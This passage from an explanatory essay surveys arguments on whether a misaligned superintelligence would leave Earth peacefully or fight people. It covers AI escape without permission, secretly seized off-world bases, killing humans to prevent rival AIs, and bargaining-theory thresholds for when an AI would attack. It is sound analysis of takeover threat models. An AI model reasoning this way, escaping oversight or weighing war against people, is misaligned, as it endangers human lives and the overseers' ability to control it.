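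The AI also takes a risk by asking to leave, because the request reveals that it has goals of its own. Redwood Research suggests that companies promise to compensate an AI for revealing this and regularly ask their AIs whether they want a deal. Otherwise, an AI might think it safer to say nothing and look for a way to leave without permission.

### Why an AI might take both Earth and space

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that a superintelligence would not leave people alone just because space has plenty of room, since it could take Earth as well. According to the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI could satisfy nearly all of its goals with one power plant and still want the rest of the universe for a single goal it could never fully achieve. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red might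 use more and more resources to make sure nobody ever repainted it.

Earth is a small part of what an AI with access to space could have, but an AI that did not care about people at all would still have no reason to spare it. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI collecting all of the Sun's light would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion by leaving a large enough gap for Earth. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay.

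Yudkowsky also argues that AIs content to leave quietly might not be the ones that matter. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. The same would happen if the AI escaped to an asteroid. Companies would keep building AIs until one stayed and did the work, and that one might have larger ambitions.

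An AI might also attack people to stop them from building a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have made one superintelligence could make another, and that killing them would probably be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. This is a stronger reason to doubt that an AI would leave peacefully than the value of Earth's sunlight, because a rival could threaten even an AI with more than enough energy.

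### How little it would cost to spare people

In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very weak preference for people's survival could outweigh the lost resources and the delay. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and points out that humanity would spend more than that on many things people hardly care about.

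He also thinks that a powerful AI could protect itself from people using very few resources. Another participant in the discussion suggests that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive. But the guards would have to be on Earth to restrain anyone. An AI that needed them for its safety would not really have left Earth, and if people could not remove the guards, it would already have accomplished much of a takeover.

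Soares replied that the essay was only about AIs that are completely indifferent to people, and that even an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might replace them with a version it liked better. He and Christiano agree that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, and disagree mainly about whether it would want to. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thinks the most likely reason is a conflict between AIs, since a few days' delay could lose one of them a large share of all future resources. An AI racing a rival into space might therefore strip Earth for materials, even though they would be a tiny fraction of what it could gather later.

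A way off Earth can leave an AI with little reason to fight, but it can also make fighting safe, so the model's result depends heavily on what the AI can lose. Suppose the AI values only sunlight, and an agreement gives it all of the Sun's output except the part that reaches Earth. If it would lose everything in a failed war, it should fight only if its chance of losing is below about one in two billion. But if it has a base so secure that it would keep all of that sunlight even after a failed attack, then L equals C and the minimum chance of winning that would justify war falls to zero. Any chance of taking Earth would then make an attack worthwhile, provided the attack itself used up nothing the AI values.

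### An agreed exit and a seized one

As its base grew, the AI would have less to lose by fighting. Suppose people agree to an exit worth 60 to the AI, and ten years later it could expect to keep 50 even if it fought and lost. It would then fight if its chance of winning was above 0.20, rather than 0.60, even though both sides had kept the agreement. Goldstein describes this as a general problem with bargains that shift power. His example is the Golan Heights, where the high ground gave whichever side held it such a military advantage that no bargain over it was possible.

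According to Goldstein, work by the political scientist James Fearon suggests that rational opponents can often keep adjusting a settlement if power shifts gradually, but that a sudden jump is more dangerous. An AI could therefore receive its supplies yearly, for as long as it kept to the agreement. Salib and Goldstein favour small, repeated trades because both sides have a reason to protect a profitable trade. A single promise not to destroy each other is hard to enforce, since nobody may be left to bring a lawsuit.

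Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that trade can restrain even a superintelligence too strong to punish. It cannot steal goods that people have not made yet, so people can threaten to make only what they need to live on unless it pays in advance. A base off Earth would need to trade for chips, but only until it could make its own. Completing a chip plant would end that dependence suddenly, and sudden changes of this kind make a settlement hard to keep.

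People would see this coming and might attack before the plant was finished, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) recommends finding ways to bind an AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because a stronger AI could demand better terms. An agreement could, for example, let the AI have a base but forbid it to make chips. That would protect people for longer but make the exit worth less to the AI.

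A seized exit would be worse from the start, because it gives the AI something to fall back on without giving people a reason to trust it. Suppose an AI secretly builds a base that would be worth 20 to it after a defeat, and people find out. If the AI expects them to retaliate, cooperating might also be worth only 20 to it. The threshold for fighting would then be zero, so the AI would gain by fighting however small its chance of winning. People who expected this would have a strong reason to strike first.

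Even an agreed exit might not prevent a war if the AI still feared what people could build. If it thought there was a 50% chance that a rival from Earth would eventually destroy it, an exit otherwise worth 60 would be worth only 30, less than the 40 it started with. Strict limits on new AI development might reassure it, but it could not easily check from an asteroid that people were keeping to them. If it did not fear people and wanted nothing more from Earth, it could leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then be no worse off than before AI. An exit is therefore most likely to prevent a war if people agree to it and the AI has little to fear from them afterwards, and most likely to cause one if the AI seizes it and still sees people as a threat.
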